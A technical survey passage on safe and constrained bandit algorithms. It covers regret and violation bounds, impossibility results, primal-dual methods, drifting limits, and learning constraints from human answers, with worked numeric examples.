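How well this works depends on the gap between the limit and the cost of the best permitted action. (The slack concerns the known safe action instead.) If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, an exploration phase of order log T rounds is enough to bring the best action into the pessimistic set. The length of this phase grows with the inverse square of the gap. After it, caution adds no regret, and total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, as in a linear bandit without a safety constraint.

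In the one-drug example, suppose more of the drug is always better and the largest available dose is 0.3. The best dose then has a cost of 0.12, and the gap is 0.08. The table shows that 25 readings are enough to establish that 0.3 is safe. But if doses go up to 1, the best permitted dose is 0.5, exactly at the limit. The pessimistic set gets closer to 0.5, but the learner can't count on ever reaching it.

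For this case, and whenever the gap is unknown, Amani and colleagues prove a weaker regret bound of order T^(2/3). Exploring for T′ rounds adds regret of up to order T′ and leaves an error of order 1/√T′ in each later round, or T/√T′ in total. The bound comes from balancing these two losses, which are equal when T′ = T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for one of order √T.

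The better rate requires a positive gap. Because losses are linear and the set of available actions is convex, a positive gap means that the learner would choose the same action if there were no limit. The unknown limit therefore makes a difference only in the harder case, where the gap is zero. Amani and colleagues also propose a variant that estimates the gap during exploration and stops exploring early if the gap looks large. It did better in simulations when the gap was positive, but they give no separate regret analysis for it. They also leave open whether the T^(2/3) rate can be improved.

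### A larger bonus to offset caution

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, obtained regret of order √T even when the limit affects the best choice. Their setting is easier because the learner gets cost readings and the limit applies only to the expected cost of each round's lottery over actions.

The lottery lets the learner test unrelated arms. In the three-treatment example, let C be the known safe arm, with a cost of 0, and let the limit be 0.4. Costs never exceed 1, so giving an untested treatment with probability 0.4 and C otherwise has an expected cost of at most 0.4, whatever the untested treatment's cost is.

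In each round the algorithm considers only lotteries whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. In an ordinary bandit, a standard uncertainty bonus is enough because the chosen option always looks at least as good as the best option really is. With a constraint, the best lottery's pessimistic cost may exceed the limit, and the algorithm could then keep choosing a mediocre one. The algorithm therefore scales up the bonus on reward and leaves the margin on cost unchanged.

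To calculate the size of the factor, let s be the slack and w the confidence radius for the best lottery.

1. The best lottery's true cost is within the limit, so its pessimistic cost exceeds the limit by at most 2w. The estimate may be too high by w, and the algorithm adds another w for caution.
2. Mixing it with the safe action brings the pessimistic cost down to the limit if the best lottery gets a share of s/(s + 2w).
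3. The safe action gets the remaining share, 2w/(s + 2w). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the mixture loses at most that much reward.
4. An extra bonus of k·w on the best lottery's share adds k·w·s/(s + 2w). This makes up for the loss when k = 2/s.

With the original bonus included, the factor is 2/s + 1, which is 6 when the slack s is 0.4 and 21 when it is 0.1. The factor does not depend on the radius w, so the same factor works in every round. For example, if w is 0.1 and the slack is 0.4, the mixture gives the best lottery a share of two thirds. It loses up to a third of a unit of reward, and the extra bonus of 5 × 0.1 × 2/3 exactly offsets that maximum loss.

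The regret bound is proportional to the factor, so it is 3.5 times as large at a slack of 0.1 as at 0.4. Confidence intervals shrink only with the square root of the number of pulls, so the larger bonus takes about 12 times as many pulls to shrink to the same size.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the safe action earns nothing. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano and colleagues account for the safe action's reward r₀, which lowers the factor to 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s. Treatment C earns 0.3, so its factor at a slack of 0.4 is 4.5 instead of 6. For a safe action that earns 0.9, the factor is only 3 even at a slack of 0.1. An existing treatment that works well is therefore a much better starting point than a placebo with the same slack.

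For the strict version of the constraint, the later paper requires that the learner be able to choose any point on the line between the safe action and any other action. Intermediate doses meet this condition, and the learner takes a smaller step towards the better action instead of using the lottery.

Some dependence on slack is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of d√T or (1 − r₀)/s², whichever is larger. If the slack is 1/√T (0.01 for 10,000 rounds) and the safe action earns at most 0.5, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

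### Direction first, then distance

A factor chosen in advance has to cover the worst case, so it stays at 21 even when the readings show the problem is easy. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) avoids a fixed factor by splitting each choice into a direction and a distance. For a drug cocktail, the direction is the proportion of each drug and the distance is the overall dose. If a cocktail does any good, a larger dose of it does more good, so the best permitted cocktail has the largest dose the limit allows for its proportions. The learner's main task is therefore to find the right proportions.

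Their algorithm, ROFUL, finds the cocktail with the highest optimistic reward in the optimistic set. It then reduces the dose, keeping the proportions the same, until the cocktail lies in the pessimistic set. If the optimistic choice is 0.6 units of one drug and 0.3 of another, and the learner can be sure only that two thirds of that dose is within the limit, it gives 0.4 and 0.2. The reduction shrinks as readings accumulate and the two sets move closer together.

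The regret bound is still of order d√T, as with a fixed factor. Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with the fixed-factor method on sets of 30 random problems with ten directions each. ROFUL did better on average when the limit was between 0.25 and 1. Between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, and the fixed-factor method's results varied less.

If the best direction beats all others by a fixed margin, ROFUL picks a wrong direction only on the order of log² T times. A variant that is given the margin can commit to one direction and search only for the right dose, so the main term of its regret bound no longer depends on the number of drugs. The remaining regret is of order √T, because the learner has to find out exactly how large a dose the limit allows.

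### Beyond linear costs

Sridharan and Yoo ask what makes safe learning possible in general. They allow any set of actions, contexts chosen by an adversary, and any family of candidate cost functions that includes the true one. Their learner gets noisy feedback on the cost of the action it takes, but full feedback on losses: after each round it can work out what the loss of every action would have been. A buyer who sees all suppliers' prices at the end of the day has full feedback, but a doctor doesn't, because she never finds out how a patient would have done on another drug. The results are therefore not strictly about bandits, and Sridharan and Yoo leave the extension to bandit feedback for future work.

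The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with the candidate functions under which all the initial safe actions are safe.
2. Use a regression method to predict the cost of each action taken. Keep the candidates whose total squared distance from these predictions is within the method's error guarantee. Those that remain form the version space.
3. Put an action in the optimistic set if at least one remaining candidate permits it, and in the pessimistic set if all of them do.
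4. Let an ordinary learning algorithm, which takes no account of safety, propose a lottery over the optimistic set.
5. Apply a mapping, a rule that turns this lottery into one over the pessimistic set.
6. Draw an action, observe the losses and the cost feedback, and repeat from step 2.

For linear costs, the mapping scales actions down, much as ROFUL does. Regret is then of order (d/b)·√T, up to logarithms, even if an adversary changes the losses in every round. Sridharan and Yoo report that the best previous bound for this problem was of order T^(2/3), from an algorithm that explored first. Instead of a number, the cost feedback can be a yes-or-no signal whose probability depends on the cost or, when there are several limits, a signal that indicates one of them and is most likely to indicate the one with the highest cost.

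For other families of cost functions, the difficulty lies in step 5. The safer lottery may earn less, and this is acceptable only if the learner gets information in return. Sridharan and Yoo therefore define a complexity measure for each round:

extra loss from the safer lottery − κ × disagreement about the cost of the action taken.

The extra loss is the worst case over possible outcomes. The disagreement is the largest difference between the costs that two remaining candidates assign to the action. κ is an exchange rate between loss and information. If the safer action loses 0.2 and the candidates differ by 0.1, a κ of 2 reduces the measure to zero. If the candidates agree, no κ can offset the loss.

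Total regret is at most the sum of these measures, plus κ times the total disagreement, plus the regret of the learning algorithm in step 4. The total disagreement stays small in many families, because every reading on a disputed action rules out some candidates. Its bound depends on the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action's cost can be predicted from the costs of the earlier ones. For linear functions, this dimension is roughly proportional to d.

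A matching impossibility result applies when the measure stays positive. For example, a drug might be harmless at every dose under one candidate function, but harmless only up to 0.3 and dangerous above that under another. Readings at doses up to 0.3 look the same in both cases, so a safe learner never finds out which function is true. If the drug is harmless at every dose and the reward equals the dose, the learner loses 0.7 in every round.

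Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version of this trap. If the average measure stays above zero in the long run for some κ, whatever the mapping, there is a set of safe actions that the learner can't expand, even if it knows their costs exactly. The best permitted action is outside this set and better than everything in it by a fixed amount, so any algorithm that respects the limit on every round has regret proportional to T. They prove this for problems without contexts, with fixed losses, and only as T goes to infinity.

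### Accepting small violations

The learner can also skip step 5 and play directly from the optimistic set. Sridharan and Yoo show that regret then depends only on the ordinary learning algorithm, and that total violation grows slowly if the eluder dimension is small. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) argue in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* that this is often the better choice. Their algorithm, DOSLB, is optimistic about both reward and cost and needs no initial safe action.

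Chen and colleagues argue that few limits in practice are as strict as they look. Engineers build in safety margins, and a slightly larger drop in a patient's liver score has practically the same effect on health. The limit also applies to a mean, so even an action that complies will sometimes have a bad outcome. They still count each round's excess over the limit separately.

Chen and colleagues also prove that when a learner has to learn a limit, either its regret or its total violation over T rounds must be at least of order √T, even if all the clearly wrong choices are far worse than the best one. In their example, the learner wants the largest x between 0 and 1 such that a·x is at most 0.25, where a is either 0.495 or 0.505. The best x is about 0.505 if a is 0.495, and about 0.495 if a is 0.505. With noisy readings, it takes on the order of 10,000 rounds to tell the two cases apart.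 A learner that compromises on 0.5 for those rounds loses about 50 units of reward if a is 0.495, or exceeds the limit by about 25 units in total if a is 0.505. The √T bound comes from making the two values of a closer as T grows.

Cautious methods incur this loss entirely as regret, while DOSLB incurs it as violation. Under mild conditions, DOSLB's regret is of order log² T and its total violation is of order √T. If the limit has any tolerance, the violation beyond it is also only of order log² T.

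Chen and colleagues tested DOSLB against a cautious method based on Thompson sampling, on a problem with two variables and one unknown limit. The best permitted action earns 2 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the cautious method had a regret of more than 7,000, about a third of the attainable reward, because it stayed far below the limit. DOSLB had almost no regret but exceeded the limit of 0.5 by a total of about 800, an average of 0.08 per round. These results favour DOSLB's optimistic approach if exceeding the limit by one unit matters about as much as losing one unit of reward. However, the test covers only one small problem, and other cautious methods may lose less.

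The totals also don't show when the violations happen. In the one-drug example, the optimistic set at first contains every dose, so a doubly optimistic learner gives the first patient the full dose, whose mean cost is 0.4, twice the limit. In return, the learner gets much better data, since 25 readings at the full dose are as informative as 625 at a dose of 0.2. Chen and colleagues consider occasional large violations acceptable in a system that runs for a long time. That may be reasonable for a website that annoys a few customers, but it is hard to justify to the first patient.

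DOSLB is also slow when many limits are unknown. The practical version solves (2d)^(U+1) optimisation problems in every round, where d is the number of variables and U is the number of unknown limits. With ten variables, that is 400 problems for one unknown limit and 160,000 for three.

### Limits on the cost that actually occurs

All these methods limit only the mean cost. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) requires the realised cost, the cost that occurs in a given round, to stay within the limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ in each round.

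In their model the learner sees a context, such as a patient's test results, and chooses a dose between 0 and 1. A known curve g, which rises from 0 to 1, describes how strongly each dose acts. It multiplies the reward, the cost and the noise in both, so larger doses have less predictable effects. If m is the patient's mean cost at full dose and σ bounds the spread of the noise, a dose is safe enough when

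g(dose) × (m + σ·√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Let g(dose) equal the dose, with m = 0.4, σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, as in the one-drug example except that the noise now grows with the dose. A limit on the mean permits a dose of 0.5, at which about half of all patients exceed the limit if the noise is symmetric. With δ = 1%, the largest dose is 0.28, which still allows about 100 violations in 10,000 rounds. To have a 99% chance of no violations over 10,000 rounds, the learner can set δ to one in a million, which lowers the largest dose to 0.22.

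This margin covers the variation between outcomes, so more data doesn't remove it. The algorithm handles uncertainty about m separately, with a pessimistic estimate of m and an optimistic estimate of the reward. It doesn't need to be given a safe action, because a dose of zero has no effect and is always safe, and known bounds on the weights and contexts guarantee that a range of small doses is safe from the first round.

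Regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound is larger when τ is small. The comparator must obey the same limit on realised cost. In the example, a learner that gives 0.28 instead of 0.5 earns 43% less, but this loss doesn't count as regret because the comparator loses the same amount.

In experiments, the algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, while a method that limits only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24%, depending on the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano also used NASA data on ageing batteries, with current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the truth, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when costs aren't linear. They leave trials on clinical data to future work. A clinic would need to know the curve g and a valid bound on the noise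 in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover a patient who reacts far more erratically than that bound allows.

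## What can be guaranteed when violations are counted and the limits change over time?

A learner that can't avoid every violation can still try to keep the total small. As with the mixed plan of treatments, the total depends on whether rounds below the limit can offset rounds above it. If a learner exceeds the limit by 0.5 in one round and stays 0.5 below it in the next, the total is zero with cancellation and 0.5 without. If c_t is the expected cost in round t and b is the limit, the two totals are

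- net violation = Σ (c_t − b)
- positive violation = Σ max(0, c_t − b).

Net violation lets rounds below the limit offset rounds above it, which suits a spending target. For a prohibition, positive violation is the better measure because it adds up only the amounts above the limit. If a learner alternates between 0.5 above and 0.5 below the limit for 10,000 rounds, its net violation is zero and its positive violation is 2,500.

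Positive violation is never smaller than net violation, so a bound on positive violation is the stronger guarantee. *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learner with low net violation may still break the limit badly in a fixed share of all rounds if it stays far enough below the limit in the others. Neither total distinguishes many small excesses from one large excess with the same sum.

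### Why no learner can handle every change

The usual goal is for regret and violation both to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no learner can always achieve this when costs change arbitrarily. They proved this for net violation, so the result holds for positive violation too.

A two-phase example shows the difficulty. A factory has a 1,000-day permit and must finish with no emissions debt. Each day it runs, it earns 1 and adds one unit of debt, while idling does neither. After day 500, it may receive equipment that makes each day of running remove one unit of debt instead of adding one. If the equipment arrives, the best plan in hindsight is to run every day, which earns 1,000 and leaves no debt. If it doesn't, the best plan is to idle throughout.

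Suppose the factory runs on N of the first 500 days. Its regret is at least 500 − N if the equipment arrives, and its final debt is at least N if it doesn't. One of these numbers is at least 250, whatever N is. With a permit ten times as long, one of them is at least 2,500, so the average per day doesn't shrink.

If the equipment never arrives, the factory cannot offset its earlier excesses. Mannor and colleagues show that the problem remains even when the learner always has a safe action. In their example the limit is zero, so a positive cost is an excess and a negative cost is a saving. A bold action always earns 1, and costs 1 in strict rounds and −1 in lax rounds. A cautious action always costs −1, and earns −1 in strict rounds and 0 in lax rounds.

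An adversary picks strict rounds until the learner's share of bold actions falls to three quarters, then picks equally many lax rounds, and then starts again. At the end of each cycle, always being bold is the best fixed plan in hindsight, with an average reward of 1 and an average cost of zero. The learner has been bold in at most seven eighths of the rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8. If the learner's share of bold actions never falls to three quarters, the strict rounds continue and its average cost stays above 0.5.

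The learner can still reach a lower target. With equal numbers of strict and lax rounds, it can guarantee an average reward of 0.5. The best plan would earn the same if it had to respect the limit separately in the strict rounds, where it earns 0, and in the lax rounds, where it earns 1. Mannor and colleagues prove that with a single constraint no learner can guarantee more.

### Conditions that restore a guarantee

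One response to the impossibility result is to assume that costs vary randomly around fixed means, as *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017) did for a related problem without bandit feedback. For bandits, Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026) obtain regret and positive violation of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*. This rate comes from the error in the learner's estimates, which is typically about 1/√t after t rounds. A learner that plays optimistically exceeds the limit by about that much, and these excesses add up to about 2√T, or 200 over 10,000 rounds. If the learner also starts with a policy known to be safe, it can keep the expected cost within the limit throughout, as Zuo and Stradi (2026) show in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* for a version with several steps per round.

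Another solution is to use a weaker comparator. The factory's comparator builds up 500 units of debt before the arrival of equipment that nobody could have counted on. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) compares the learner only with plans that stay within the budget over every window of K rounds. If the windows are short, the best such plan idles for almost all of the first 500 days, so a factory that idles until day 500 has little regret relative to it.

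*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) measures regret against a comparator that must stay within the limit in every round but can change its action probabilities as rewards and costs change. The regret bound is of order √(PT), where P is the total change in those probabilities. A complete switch from one action to another adds 2 to P, so ten switches in 10,000 rounds give a bound of about 450, ignoring constants and logarithms. Net violation is of order √T however often the comparator switches. The paper assumes that one mix of actions stays below the limit by a fixed margin in every round, and that the learner knows P. If the learner doesn't know P, the regret bound in this example rises to about 2,100.

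A strictly feasible action, which stays below the limit by at least some margin ρ in every round, gives a different kind of guarantee. As with refillable budgets, the learner can mix it with the most rewarding action. If costs are at most 1, the mixture's expected cost is at most zero when the most rewarding action has probability

p = ρ / (1 + ρ).

The learner can therefore aim to earn that share of what the best action would earn with no limit. With ρ = 0.25, the share is 20%. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024) prove in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* that no learner can guarantee a larger share while keeping net violation growing more slowly than T.

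A variant of the factory example shows why. Suppose idling removes 0.25 units of debt a day but may remove almost none after day 500. To be safe, the factory can run on only 100 of the first 500 days, because idling on the other 400 removes just 100 units. But if running removes debt and earns nothing after day 500, a factory that ran every day would earn 500 and finish without debt. A factory that ran on only 100 of the first 500 days would earn 100, or 20% of that.

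An algorithm with "best-of-both-worlds" guarantees has low regret when the constraints are stable and earns a fixed share of the best reward when an adversary picks them, without being told in advance which case applies. In *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues gave the first such algorithm for general long-term constraints.

### Keeping the price bounded

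Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli get both guarantees from a primal-dual method. Like the method for refillable budgets, it pairs an algorithm that picks actions with one that sets a penalty weight λ. With one constraint and a limit of zero, the first algorithm's score is f − λg, where f is the reward and g is the quantity being limited. After each round, the second algorithm changes λ to λ + ηg, or to zero if that is negative. The step size η is of order 1/√T.

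Each unit of excess raises the price by η, so net violation is at most the final price divided by η. If the price stays below a constant, net violation is therefore at most of order √T. If the price can grow without limit, this argument gives no useful bound. High prices also widen the range of scores, and the action-picker's regret grows with that range. At a price of 50, for example, scores can range from −50 to 51.

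If the learner knows the margin ρ, it can cap the price at 1/ρ. At that price the safe action scores at least 1, and any action above the limit scores less than 1. For general constraints, the learner often doesn't know ρ, and early rounds may not show how large the margin will be later.

Even with a suitable cap on the price, ordinary low-regret algorithms can fail. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli give an example with three phases, here with 300 rounds each and ρ = 0.5. A safe action always has reward 0 and cost −0.5. Action X has reward 1 in the first phase only, and action Y has reward 1 in the second phase only. Both have cost 0 until the third phase, when their cost is 0.5. The price is zero for the first two phases and then jumps to its cap of 2.

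Suppose the action-picker plays X in the first phase and Y in the second and third. It scores 600 in the first two phases and −300 in the third, for a total of 300. The safe action would also have scored 300, all of it in the third phase, and X or Y alone would have scored 0. The action-picker therefore has no regret, although it has exceeded the limit by 150. The price-setter has no regret either. The violation grows in proportion to the length of the phases.

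The remedy is to require the action-picker to have low regret over every stretch of rounds, as the price-setter needed to for refillable budgets. In the third phase alone, the safe action outscores Y by 600, so an action-picker with low regret over that phase has to switch. This requirement also keeps the price bounded. When the price is well above 1/ρ, the safe action outscores everything above the limit, so the action-picker moves to actions below the limit and the price falls. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli prove that with m constraints the prices almost certainly never add up to more than 13m/ρ, even though the algorithm doesn't know ρ.

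With K arms and stable costs, regret is of order (m²/ρ²)·√(KT) and net violation is of order (m²/ρ)·√(KT), up to logarithms. Against an adversary, the violation bound is the same, and the learner earns the share ρ/(1 + ρ) minus a term of the same order as the regret bound for stable costs. These bounds can be uninformative unless the run is very long. With one constraint, three arms and ρ = 0.1, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is about 17,000, which is more than the learner could lose.

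*Beyond Primal-Dual Methods* uses no dual variables. The learner estimates each arm's cost and plays within the optimistic set. An ordinary average reacts slowly to change. If an arm has 1,000 readings at 0.5 below the limit and its cost then jumps to 0.5 above, the average takes another 1,000 readings to reach the limit. The algorithm therefore gives recent readings more weight when net violation builds up. If costs are stable, the violation almost certainly stays too small to trigger this, and the estimate remains an ordinary average.

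The resulting regret bound doesn't depend on the number of constraints, and the violation bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. When costs are stable, the algorithm doesn't need a strictly feasible action, rewards can be adversarial, and positive violation is also of order √T. Here too the constants are large. With three arms, one constraint and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on net violation drops below the trivial bound of T only after about 270,000 rounds. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the proof guarantees.

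### Limits that drift

A guaranteed share of 20% is a poor result if costs hardly change. Stradi and colleagues therefore let the guarantee weaken gradually with the amount of change. Their measure C is the total distance between the actual mean costs in each round and the fixed set of costs that fits the whole run best:

C = min over g of Σ_t Σ_a |g_t(a) − g(a)|.

The comparator is the best fixed mix of arms that meets the limit on average over the whole run. If the learner sees every arm's cost after each round, regret and positive violation are both of order √T + C, even if it sees only the chosen arm's reward. If it also sees only the chosen arm's cost, the bound on positive violation stays the same, but the regret bound rises to order √T + C√T.

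The difference comes from arms that the learner rarely plays. Drift can shift an average of n readings by up to C/n. With full feedback, n grows every round, so the error shrinks. With bandit feedback, the learner may stop playing a good arm that appeared to exceed the limit early on, so the error in that arm's average remains. The bandit algorithm therefore starts by playing each arm about √T times, which reduces the error to about C/√T per round, or C√T in total. It also requires a single arm that is below the limit in every round, whereas the full-feedback version requires only a mix of arms that is.

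The next table applies these bounds to 10,000 rounds in which one arm's cost changes by 0.5. It omits constants, logarithms and the margin ρ.

| Change | C | Regret bound, full feedback | Regret bound, bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception lasting 20 rounds | 10 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Permanent change 100 rounds before the end | 50 | 150 | 5,100 |
| Permanent change halfway through | 2,500 | 2,600 | Above 10,000, so no guarantee |

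Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some gap between full and bandit feedback is unavoidable when C is of order √T and rewards are adversarial, but they have not proved it.

### New cases under a fixed rule

Sometimes the rule stays fixed while the cases change, as when users adapt their posts to earlier decisions made under a website's moderation policy. Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, let an adversary choose the contexts but assume that expected reward and cost are fixed functions of the context and the action. Their algorithm reduces the problem to regression, which predicts numbers from past examples.

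1. A regression method, such as a neural network, predicts the reward and cost of each action in the current context.
2. The learner scores each action by its predicted reward minus a price times its predicted cost. The price rises with the total excess so far.
3. The learner picks an action at random, with probability 1/(μ + 2γ × gap). The gap is the distance from the best score, γ controls exploration, and μ makes the probabilities add up to one.
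4. The learner observes the reward and cost and passes them to the regression method.

With γ = 20 and gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the learner picks the three actions with probabilities of about 76%, 19% and 5%.

The guarantees depend on the comparator and on U, the regression method's total squared error. If the comparator uses only actions that never exceed the limit, regret and net violation are at most of order √(KTU), up to logarithmic factors. If it can mix actions above and below the limit, provided the mix meets the limit in expectation in each round, both bounds rise to order √K·T^(3/4)·U^(1/4). Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, while √T is 100. These results don't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because neither comparator can exceed the limit in expectation in one round and make up for it later.

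For a budget B that applies to the whole run, the bound on total cost includes a term of order B·log T, so the learner may exceed the budget by a logarithmic factor. A later version, *Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026), shows that such logarithmic factors are unavoidable.

### When the rule is revised

If an overseer announces a revision to the rule, the learner can discard its old cost data and start again. If costs are stable under each version, two runs of 5,000 rounds have a combined bound of order 2√5,000, or about 141, compared with 100 for a single run of 10,000. This bound applies to both regret and positive violation, with each period measured against the version then in force. If versions alternate, the learner can instead treat the current version as part of the context. The cost is then a fixed function again, and Sarkar and Sinha's guarantees hold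 for any order of versions, provided the regression method can represent all of them.

Unannounced rule changes are harder to handle because the learner can detect a stricter rule only by breaking it and observing the violation. The drift bounds work well for brief exceptions, but a permanent change halfway through makes C proportional to T. The comparator in those bounds may also offset violations of the new version with restraint under the old one. This may be reasonable for a spending target, but a prohibition needs a comparator that obeys each version while it is in force.

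Si Salem's comparator does this. If rewards stay the same, one revision adds at most 2 to P, so regret remains of order √T. But the guarantee covers only net violation, so the learner may still offset breaches of the new rule with slack from the old one.

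## How much can be learned from people who answer questions or flag violations?

A learner that can ask people about an action before using it doesn't have to find a limit by crossing it. Answering takes people's time, so the aim is to find a good permitted action with as few questions as possible. Other overseers only flag violations they see. This is less work for them, but the learner gets the information only after it has acted.

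### Asking before deployment

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies the first situation. In one of its examples, a car manufacturer has to choose among several ready-made controllers, the programs that drive the car. The manufacturer knows each controller's reward because travel time is easy to compute, but it has to ask people whether the ride feels safe and comfortable. People judge the rides in a simulation, where a bad ride harms nobody, so the learner may test controllers that violate the constraint as long as the one it finally recommends satisfies it.

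As in the safe linear bandit, reward and cost are weighted sums of the d features of each arm x, but here the learner already knows the reward weights. It repeatedly picks an arm and receives a noisy reading of its cost, until it can identify the best permitted arm with an error probability of at most δ. If the limit is also unknown, the learner treats it as one more weight, on a feature that is the same for every arm. This works only if the readings measure the distance between an arm's cost and the limit, because readings of the cost alone give no information about the limit.

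The algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), works as follows.

1. Put every arm on a list of uncertain arms.
2. Choose the mix of questions that most reduces the largest uncertainty about any arm on the list.
3. Ask enough of them to make the confidence intervals half as wide as in the previous round.
4. Estimate the cost weights from this round's answers, and compute an interval for each arm's cost.
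5. Take an arm off the list if its whole interval is above the limit (forbidden) or within it (permitted).
6. Take off every arm that earns less than the best arm found to be permitted.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty, then recommend the best permitted arm.

Suppose there are five controllers, and the first round gives these intervals for discomfort, measured from the limit:

| Journey time | Discomfort minus limit | Result |
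|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.2 to 0.7 | Forbidden |
| 22 minutes | −0.1 to 0.4 | Still uncertain |
| 24 minutes | −0.6 to −0.1 | Permitted |
| 26 minutes | −0.3 to 0.2 | Dropped, slower than a permitted controller |
| 28 minutes | −0.2 to 0.3 | Dropped, slower than a permitted controller |

From now on, the learner only has to determine whether the 22-minute controller is permitted. It never determines whether the two slowest are permitted, because the answer can't change its recommendation.

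Learning is faster when the learner is free to test forbidden arms. Lindner and colleagues adapted the cautious approach of Amani and colleagues, which tries only arms already known to be safe, and compared it with a variant of ACOL. The cautious method got stuck on most of the test problems. On a problem designed so that it could succeed, it needed far more questions than the ACOL variant.

### How many questions are necessary

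Lindner and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions. Let c(x) be the distance between an arm's cost and the limit, and let u(x) be the variance of the learner's estimate of that cost multiplied by the number of questions asked. If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1, the expected number of questions is at least

2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) × max u(x)/c(x)².

The maximum covers only the best permitted arm and the arms that earn at least as much. The proof uses the smallest change to the cost weights that would produce a different best arm. Such a change must either make the current best arm forbidden or make a better one permitted, and the learner has to ask enough questions to rule out both.

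In the worst case, with the best possible choice of questions, the maximum equals d/C², where d is the number of dimensions and C is the distance from the limit to the closest arm. The worst case occurs when all arms are equally close to the limit and answers about one arm reveal nothing about the others. With ten dimensions and a distance of 0.1, the maximum is 10/0.01 = 1,000. Halving the distance to 0.05 raises it to 4,000. For an error probability of 5%, the factor in front is about 4.2, which gives about 4,200 questions at the first distance and 17,000 at the second.

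ACOL matches this worst case up to logarithmic factors. Each round halves the width of the intervals, which takes about four times as many questions, so halving the distance to the limit adds one more round, the longest. When arms share features, ACOL can do much better than the worst case. In one synthetic test, Lindner and colleagues added dimensions that did not affect where the limit lay. Methods that spread their questions evenly needed more questions with each added dimension, while ACOL needed about the same number.

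To get its guarantee, ACOL discards all earlier answers at the start of each round. Its narrow confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used in the estimate. Intervals that allow for such dependence are wider by a factor of about √d. A greedy version of ACOL uses the wider intervals, keeps all its data and can stop after any question, but its guarantee is weaker.

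### A test in a driving simulator

For a more realistic test, Lindner and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway with a second car. The reward was for driving at a target speed. The cost combined several driving faults, with the highest weights on getting too close to other cars and driving backwards, and the lowest on poor alignment with the road. The learner could try any controller from a fixed set and got a yes-or-no answer on whether it was acceptable.

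ACOL needed about 100,000 answers to guarantee that it had found the best permitted controller, fewer than the other methods with guarantees. At ten seconds per answer, that would take one person almost 280 hours. Lindner and colleagues replaced the guaranteed confidence intervals with narrower ones whose width they tuned by hand. This reduced the number of answers to about 1,000, which would take under three hours. Above a certain width, the algorithm still found the right controller every time.

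Finding that width, however, required knowing which controller was right, and a manufacturer that knew this would not need to ask questions. A width tuned on one synthetic problem also gave correct answers on the others, which is some evidence that one setting can work for several problems. But the answers came from a simulator using a fixed formula, whereas people might change their minds. The learner also had the complete list of features that the formula used. If passengers objected to something missing from the list, such as jerky braking, asking more questions wouldn't correct the mistake.

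### Using a learned constraint for a new task

Once a learner knows what people object to, it can treat this as a constraint, or it can multiply the amount of objectionable behavior by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the reward as a penalty. Lindner and colleagues compared the two in the highway simulator. They kept the driving rules the same but tested two new situations. In the first, the car had to pull over to the right instead of holding its speed, and in the second, three vehicles blocked the road. A penalty suited to the original task was too strong in the first situation, so the car failed to pull over, and too weak in the second, so it tried to drive through the blockade. With a constraint, the car pulled over in the first situation and stopped in the second.

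A small example shows why one price can't serve every task. Let the limit on cost be 1.

| Task | Choice that should win | Alternative | Price needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Keep back: reward 0.8, cost 0.5 | Pass too close: reward 1, cost 1.5 | Above 0.2 |
| Pull over | Change lanes: reward 0.1, cost 0.4 | Stay in lane: reward 0, cost 0 | Below 0.25 |
| Blocked road | Stop: reward 0, cost 0 | Squeeze through: reward 1, cost 1.5 | Above 0.67 |

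No penalty rate meets all three conditions, but the limit of 1 gives the right choice every time. The rate needed depends on how much reward is at stake, just as the rate for the scarce drug depended on how much was left. A penalty also applies to costs well within the limit, so it discourages the harmless lane change.

In the simulator, even when each task had its own penalty, the smallest penalty that kept the car within the limit always led to a lower reward than the constrained solution. This is good evidence for storing people's objections as a constraint, as long as the rule stays the same. But both methods were given the correct cost weights. ACOL may estimate these only roughly, because it stops collecting answers once the best solution to the current task is clear. In the five-controller example, a new task that favoured the 26-minute controller would require more questions.

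### When the reward is unknown too

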